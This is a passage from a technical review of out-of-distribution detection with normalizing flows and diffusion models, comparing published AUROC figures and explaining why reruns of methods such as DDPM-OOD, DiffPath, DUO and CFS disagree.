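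The results of Graham and colleagues show this pattern, with WAIC and likelihood differing by at most 0.004 on all 15 of their dataset pairs. But the unit cannot explain every failure. In the experiments of Morningstar and colleagues, WAIC lowered the AUROC on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 from 0.990 to 0.802, so the variance clearly mattered, yet WAIC did not correct the failure on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Their models must have disagreed differently from those in the original ensemble.

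The likelihood ratio's fall from 0.931 to 0.064 coincided with changes in both the model and the tuning. (Serrà and colleagues quote the original result as 0.912, probably from an earlier version of the paper.) Morningstar and colleagues used Glow for both the main and background models and fixed the rate of damage at 15%. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, their ratio and plain likelihood gave nearly identical AUROCs on every OOD dataset (both 0.914 on CelebA, for example), so subtracting the background model's likelihood evidently had almost no effect on the ranking.

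Morningstar and colleagues speculate that the ratio suits autoregressive models better because they split the likelihood into separate terms for each pixel. The damaged training images may also matter, because PixelCNN++ predicts a mixture of distributions for every pixel value and can combine a narrow peak for intact values with a broad spread for random ones. Glow's scale-and-shift layers can't allow for occasional random values as directly, so Glow may learn a background model too vague to be useful. But the method can work on some flows, since Kim and Yoon obtained 0.851 with a likelihood ratio on ResFlow, which has no coupling layers.

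The density of states results reproduce well on SVHN but not on CelebA's faces. For CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, Graham and colleagues obtained 0.546, compared with 0.976 and 0.995 in the original paper. Plain Glow likelihood, without the correction, also differed, scoring 0.523 in the rerun and 0.914 in the original. Differences in how the two groups cropped or resized the CelebA images could explain the gap.

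### An entropic correction from 2026

Kim and Yoon's method starts from their finding that slight noise on SVHN images stops flows from giving them high likelihoods. If noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ turns the OOD distribution $Q$ into $Q'$, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\log p_\theta] \ge \frac{D}{2}\log\!\left(e^{2H(Q)/D} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\right) - H(P) - D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

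where $P$ is the ID distribution. The first term on the right is a lower limit on the entropy of the noisy OOD images, and it grows with the noise. Enough noise therefore guarantees that ID images have the higher average log-likelihood.

A detector does not know which images are OOD, so Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM) uses a pretrained network to decide how much noise each image receives:

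1. Compute features of the ID training images with a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet, and store them.
2. Find the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between the test image's features and any stored features.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4\,(1-\lambda)$ to the test image.
4. Use the flow's likelihood for the noisy image as the detection score.

An image with a similarity of 0.95 receives noise of standard deviation 0.02, and one with a similarity of 0.75 receives 0.10. The table gives AUROCs with ResFlow. In the noise-only version, the flow receives the noise without the image.

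| Pair | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction greatly improves on the raw likelihood, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the pretrained network. Similarity alone is at least as good on every pair in the table. Removing the image also does no harm, because the flow then measures only the strength of the noise, which the similarity has already determined. Kim and Yoon present the result as evidence that entropy influences a flow's likelihood more than meaning does, and do not claim to beat similarity alone.

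They also tested whether the flow adds anything when similarity is a poor indicator of whether an image is out of distribution. With artificial similarity values that had an AUROC of 0.759 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, SPEM reached 0.816. But ResFlow's uncorrected likelihood already scores 0.997 on that pair, so the noise in the similarity values removed most of a signal that needed no correction. The tests on damaged handwritten digits are more useful evidence. In those, SPEM matched or beat real similarity values when the damage changed an image's entropy, but not when the damage was geometric.

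### Choosing the flow to compare with

How much a diffusion model outperforms flows depends on which score is used for the flows. In the experiments of Graham and colleagues, DDPM-OOD reached 0.979 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, compared with 0.061 for Glow's likelihood, 0.886 for typicality and 0.964 for density of states. They computed all three flow scores on Glow models they had trained themselves. DiffPath-6D, which scored 0.910 with its CelebA model, would beat typicality but lose to density of states and to input complexity with FLIF.

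The model and the code affect the results as much as the choice of correction does. A likelihood ratio score of 0.064 or a WAIC score of 0.060 may come from an honest rerun, but beating it is little evidence of beating the method at its best. The highest published figure isn't always a fair target either, since none of these reruns reproduced WAIC's 1.000.

A fair comparison also has to account for outside training data. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, DDPM-OOD depends on AlexNet's features, while density of states needs only a flow trained on CIFAR-10. SPEM uses an ImageNet classifier, so its score of 0.992 should be compared with those of other detectors that use pretrained features.

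## Head-to-head comparisons and why their numbers disagree

Two papers compared many of these detectors and ranked them differently. Heng and colleagues published their comparison alongside DiffPath in 2024, and Javid and colleagues published theirs alongside DUO in 2026. The table gives both papers' AUROCs for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, along with the figure from the paper that introduced each method.

| Method | Original paper | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
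|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.979 | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| LMD | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.821 |
| Multiscale score matching | 0.955 to 0.991 | 0.957 | – |
| DiffPath, CelebA model | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.729 |
| GEPC | 0.842 | – | 0.750 |
| SCOPED | 0.814 | – | 0.658 |
| Density of states (Glow) | 0.955 to 0.973 | 0.955 | 0.752 |
| WAIC (Glow) | 1.000 | 0.143 | 0.760 |

The five diffusion detectors in the last column all score lower there than in their original papers, by 0.13 on average. DUO scored 0.986 and EigenScore 0.810 in the same comparison.

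### Averages over different pairs

The highest average in the earlier comparison is 0.945, for multiscale score matching. In the later one, DUO has the highest average, 0.897, followed by EigenScore with 0.838. These averages cover different pairs of datasets. Both papers test the same nine pairs made from CIFAR-10, SVHN, CelebA and CIFAR-100. Heng and colleagues add three pairs with Textures as the OOD dataset, on which multiscale score matching scores at least 0.986. Javid and colleagues add three with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, on which most detectors do badly. Averaging only the nine shared pairs gives a fairer comparison.

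| Method | Heng, all pairs | Heng, shared pairs | Javid, shared pairs | Javid, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiscale score matching | 0.945 | 0.928 | – | – |
| DiffPath, CelebA model | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.813 | 0.784 |
| Density of states | – | 0.928 | 0.726 | 0.693 |
| LMD | 0.865 | 0.868 | 0.816 | 0.771 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.746 | 0.742 | 0.886 | 0.817 |
| EigenScore | – | – | 0.925 | 0.838 |
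| DUO | – | – | 0.969 | 0.897 |

DUO outperforms multiscale score matching on the dataset pairs they share, but the two results come from different diffusion models. Javid and colleagues call EigenScore the strongest baseline, but they did not test multiscale score matching.

The results disagree even on the same pairs. Heng and colleagues rank DiffPath first, LMD second and DDPM-OOD last of the three. In the later comparison, DDPM-OOD is clearly ahead and the other two are almost tied.

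### Tracing the differences

The 0.390 for DDPM-OOD is close to the 0.402 that Graham and colleagues obtained when they dropped LPIPS and used squared error alone. Heng and colleagues may have done the same, but they don't say in their appendix how they measured reconstruction error. They say only that they used official code and public checkpoints where possible, and link to the DDPM-OOD code. Their description of the method mentions perceptual quality, which LPIPS measures.

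The other dataset pairs provide indirect evidence. The first two columns below come from the original paper.

| Pair | Squared error alone | Squared error and LPIPS | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.402 | 0.979 | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.703 | 0.685 | 0.659 | 0.642 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.990 | 0.795 | 0.922 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.775 | 1.000 | 0.636 | 0.992 |
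| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.963 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.996 |

Heng and colleagues' results differ from the squared-error column by 0.05 on average and from the combined column by 0.20. Javid and colleagues' results differ from the combined column by only 0.03. A missing LPIPS term is therefore the most likely cause, although confirming this would require the code that produced the 0.390.

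A smaller computing budget does not explain why the numbers disagree. Heng and colleagues used 350 network evaluations per image instead of the original 5,050, and Javid and colleagues also list 350, but Graham and colleagues reached 0.966 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN with only 343.

The disagreement over LMD is harder to explain. Heng and colleagues reproduced the original AUROCs to within 0.005 on four pairs (ID dataset first): CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, SVHN vs CIFAR-10 and SVHN vs CIFAR-100. Javid and colleagues agree on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, but their results are 0.13 to 0.17 lower on the other three. They scored only 500 ID and 500 OOD images per pair, but the standard error at an AUROC of 0.82 is still only about 0.013, far too small to account for the difference. Preprocessing is also an unlikely cause, because CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are already 32×32. The remaining possible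 causes are the diffusion model and the implementation details. Javid and colleagues trained their models with EDM, and their appendix doesn't report LMD results with any other model.

For the flow methods, Heng and colleagues took WAIC's 0.143 from Morningstar and colleagues, and their density of states figure matches Morningstar's original result. Javid and colleagues say they followed Morningstar's scoring protocol, but they don't describe their Glow models. The 0.752 for density of states looks unusually low, since Graham and colleagues obtained 0.964 with Glow models they trained themselves.

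DiffPath's results can depend heavily on the diffusion model it uses. Both groups used a model trained on CelebA, but Heng and colleagues trained theirs in the style of Improved DDPM, while Javid and colleagues used EDM. With SVHN as the in-distribution dataset and CelebA as the out-of-distribution one, Heng and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.979 and Javid and colleagues report 0.328. When the datasets are swapped, the EDM version scores 0.964. This could happen if SVHN's path statistics are widely spread and CelebA's form a tight cluster near the middle. CelebA images would then look typical under a density fitted to SVHN, but a density fitted to CelebA would reject most SVHN images.

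### How resizing gives the answer away

The resizing test that showed that DiffPath responds to blur on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA also covered the other dataset pairs. Heng and colleagues used an ImageNet model that takes 64×64 images, so they had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images and shrink the CelebA ones.

Enlarging an image from 1,024 pixels to 4,096 adds no information. The software computes the new pixels as weighted averages of their neighbours, so the enlarged image has no detail finer than the original pixels and looks blurred. A face that has only been shrunk keeps sharp detail down to the size of a pixel. A detector can therefore separate the two datasets by sharpness alone. A denoiser is sensitive to this difference because smooth images are easier to denoise.

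The table shows DiffPath-6D's results under this uneven resizing and under matched resizing, which first shrinks the larger images to the smaller dataset's original size.

| Pair | Uneven resizing | Matched resizing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.999 | 0.502 |
| CIFAR-10 vs Textures | 0.999 | 0.841 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.807 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.843 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 1.000 | 0.964 |
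| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Average of 12 pairs | 0.942 | 0.850 |

The average falls by 0.092, more than DUO's lead of 0.059 over EigenScore. Careless image resizing could therefore produce a larger reported improvement than most new detectors achieve.

### Testing detectors on the same diffusion models

In *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026) designed a protocol to remove several of these differences. Every detector uses the same trained diffusion network (the "backbone"), the same preprocessing and the same split of the data into fitting and test images. The protocol also counts how many times each detector runs the network.

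It also matches noise levels across networks. A timestep number is not enough for this, because networks use different noise schedules. In the original DDPM's thousand-step schedule, timestep 100 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.34 relative to the image. In the 4,000-step cosine schedule that Heng and colleagues used, timestep 100 adds only about 0.05. The protocol instead specifies the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio,

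$$\lambda = \log\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2}$$

and converts it to the nearest timestep for Improved DDPM or the corresponding noise strength for EDM.

The same paper introduces a detector called Canonical Feature Snapshots (CFS), which reads the network's internal activations instead of its output. Most image diffusion models are U-Nets, in which an encoder reduces the image to coarser and coarser feature maps and a decoder builds it back up. CFS works in four steps:

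1. Add a small amount of noise to the image and pass it through the network once.
2. Record the feature maps from one block deep in the encoder and one late in the decoder.
3. Summarise each channel of each map by its mean and standard deviation over all positions.
4. Compare each of these numbers with its usual value on ID images.

If $z_j$ is one of the $D$ numbers from a block, and $\mu_j$ and $v_j$ are its mean and variance over ID images, the block's score is

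$$S(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{v_j}$$

The detector averages the two blocks' scores and flags the image as OOD if the average is high. It selects the blocks using only ID images, favoring those whose features vary a lot between images but little between noisy copies of the same image.

Rouzoumka and colleagues used the same twelve pairs of datasets as Heng and colleagues. They scored all twelve with a single CIFAR-10 model, then repeated the test with a CelebA model. The table gives the average AUROCs.

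| Detector | CIFAR-10 model, Improved DDPM | CIFAR-10 model, EDM | CelebA model, Improved DDPM | CelebA model, EDM | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiscale score matching | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 10 |
| DiffPath | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 | 10 |
| GEPC | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 | 8 |
| DDPM-OOD, squared error | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 | 364 |
| CFS, decoder block only | 0.886 | 0.919 | 0.907 | 0.914 | 1 |
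| CFS, both blocks | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 | 1 |

With a single network evaluation, CFS is ahead in all four settings. It also leads clearly on the hardest pairs. Rouzoumka and colleagues took the lowest AUROC over the OOD datasets for each of the three ID datasets, then averaged them. With the CIFAR-10 EDM model, this average is 0.814 for CFS and 0.689 for multiscale score matching.

The older methods rank in the same order as in Heng and colleagues, with multiscale score matching ahead of DiffPath and DDPM-OOD far behind. But multiscale score matching leads DiffPath by only 0.004 in one setting, and the choice of network can matter more than the choice of detector. GEPC gains 0.158 in the CIFAR-10 setting when EDM replaces Improved DDPM, which almost closes its gap to DiffPath.

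### How fair the shared test is

Because the pairs share one diffusion model, eight of the twelve in each setting have an ID dataset that the model never trained on. The test therefore measures how well a detector can use a general-purpose network, rather than how well it recognises images unlike the network's training data.

This puts DDPM-OOD at a disadvantage because it always treats high error as a sign of OOD data. With one shared model, an image has the same reconstruction errors whichever dataset counts as ID. If SVHN images have lower errors than CIFAR-10 images, the detector will fail on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and succeed on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, and the two AUROCs will add up to about 1. The sum is only approximate because the detector standardises the errors on ID images. Six of the twelve pairs are reversed versions of one another, so their AUROCs average about 0.5 however good the reconstructions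 are. CFS avoids this problem because it flags unusually low values as well as high ones.

The appendix also confirms that this version of DDPM-OOD uses squared error without LPIPS, so its average of about 0.55 is weak evidence of how well the original method performs.

Rouzoumka and colleagues also changed the other detectors to fit them into a common framework. The original multiscale score matching and DiffPath start from a clean image, whereas the new versions add noise first. The new DiffPath also reduces the predicted noise to one number per noise level before computing its six statistics. Heng and colleagues reported DiffPath averages of 0.853 with a CIFAR-10 model and 0.931 with a CelebA model, compared with 0.778 and 0.829 for Improved DDPM networks in the new comparison. Some of CFS's lead may come from these changes. Rouzoumka and colleagues left out EigenScore because it was much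 slower and some public checkpoints didn't run reliably, and they left out SCOPED because they couldn't produce a suitable rerun.

Other results suggest that the signal in the internal features is real. With the Improved DDPM network trained on CIFAR-10, the average stayed at 0.887 when the usual values were estimated from only 100 ID images. Replacing the simple score with a nearest-neighbour distance raised it to 0.910, and to 0.950 with EDM. Changing the random seed shifted the averages by less than 0.001. The noise level matters far more, since CFS fell to 0.497 at high noise, where little of the image remains.

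Rouzoumka and colleagues also prove that adding encoder features to decoder features cannot reduce the separation between ID and OOD data if both follow Gaussians with the same covariance. The theorem assumes a detector that accounts for correlations between features, which CFS does not do. This may be why the second block slightly lowered the average with the CIFAR-10 EDM model, from 0.919 to 0.916.

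### What the detectors cost

The number of network evaluations per image ranges from one for CFS to about 10,000 for LMD. Javid and colleagues also timed six of the detectors, scoring one image at a time on an A100 GPU.

| Detector | Network evaluations | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 |
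| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 |

The running time depends on how many evaluations can run at once. Each step of DiffPath depends on the result of the one before, so its ten evaluations take as long as DUO's 197, which are largely independent. LMD also runs in long chains of steps, and it takes 20 times as long as EigenScore with only 1.4 times as many evaluations.

Running evaluations in parallel helps less when there are many images to score, because a batch of images can already use the GPU's full capacity. Heng and colleagues report that one DiffPath step takes 0.25 seconds for a batch of 256 small images on an A5000 GPU, so ten steps take about 0.01 seconds per image. For a large archive, the number of evaluations is therefore a better guide to total computing time than the time to score one image alone.

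Using more evaluations per image does not reliably improve detection. In the comparison by Heng and colleagues, multiscale score matching has a higher average than LMD and uses only ten evaluations. DUO beats EigenScore with about a thirty-fifth of the evaluations.

### Near-OOD performance

The diffusion-based scores in Heng and colleagues' comparison all fall between 0.519 and 0.615 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, two sets of photographs alike in size and style. EigenScore and DUO are clear exceptions in Javid and colleagues' results.

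| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 vs TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.462 | 0.570 | 0.457 |
| LMD | 0.601 | 0.569 | 0.592 | 0.558 |
| GEPC | 0.582 | 0.427 | 0.634 | 0.629 |
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.475 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 | 0.899 | 0.755 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 | 0.952 | 0.855 |

DUO's 0.876 is stronger evidence than EigenScore's result because DUO uses no OOD images. Shoushtari and colleagues used OOD images to help choose EigenScore's noise levels for each pair, and the default settings that Javid and colleagues used may include those choices. *Projection Regret* also does better than most, with 0.775 on a version of CIFAR-100 without the overlapping categories. Among non-diffusion methods, Heng and colleagues list 0.830 for Improved CD, an energy-based model, which assigns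 each image an unnormalized density. Two other energy-based models reach only 0.500 and 0.620.

None of the six detectors does well on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10. A model trained on a hundred kinds of object has probably learned most of what it needs to process CIFAR-10's ten. Javid and colleagues found something similar when they applied DUO to recordings of simulated robots. DUO detected random movements with an AUROC of at least 0.997, but it scored between 0.513 and 0.579 when the ID recordings included movements much like the OOD ones.

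DiffPath's near-perfect scores on TinyImageNet are suspicious, since it performs close to chance at separating the two CIFAR datasets. In its original paper, with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the ImageNet version averaged 0.607 over CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It scored 0.580 on CIFAR-100 in the main results, which implies roughly 0.63 on TinyImageNet. Javid and colleagues used a different diffusion model, but they also had to shrink TinyImageNet's 64×64 photographs to 32×32. Their DiffPath scores jump similarly between two collections of scene photographs, from 0.618 on LSUN to 0.911 on iSUN. Traces of resizing could explain both jumps and might also help DUO on TinyImageNet, but Javid and colleagues don't report testing for such traces.

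### Points of agreement

The two broad comparisons agree most clearly on likelihood. In both, raw likelihood has the second-lowest average of the diffusion-based scores, above only the likelihood corrected for compressed size. The two papers agree on this even though they disagree on how strongly diffusion models favour SVHN over CIFAR-10. Rouzoumka and colleagues didn't test likelihood.

Squared reconstruction error also fails on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN in every paper that reports it separately for a model trained on CIFAR-10, so DDPM-OOD depends on LPIPS for this pair.

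There is no similar agreement on the best detector. DUO leads in the paper that introduced it, and CFS leads in its own. The evidence for multiscale score matching is stronger in one respect, because Heng and colleagues found that it beat their own method, but its average fell from 0.945 to between 0.79 and 0.88 in the shared-model test. None of the three comparisons includes DUO alongside either CFS or multiscale score matching. Since changing only the network moved GEPC's average by 0.158, we can't tell from the published figures which of these three is best.
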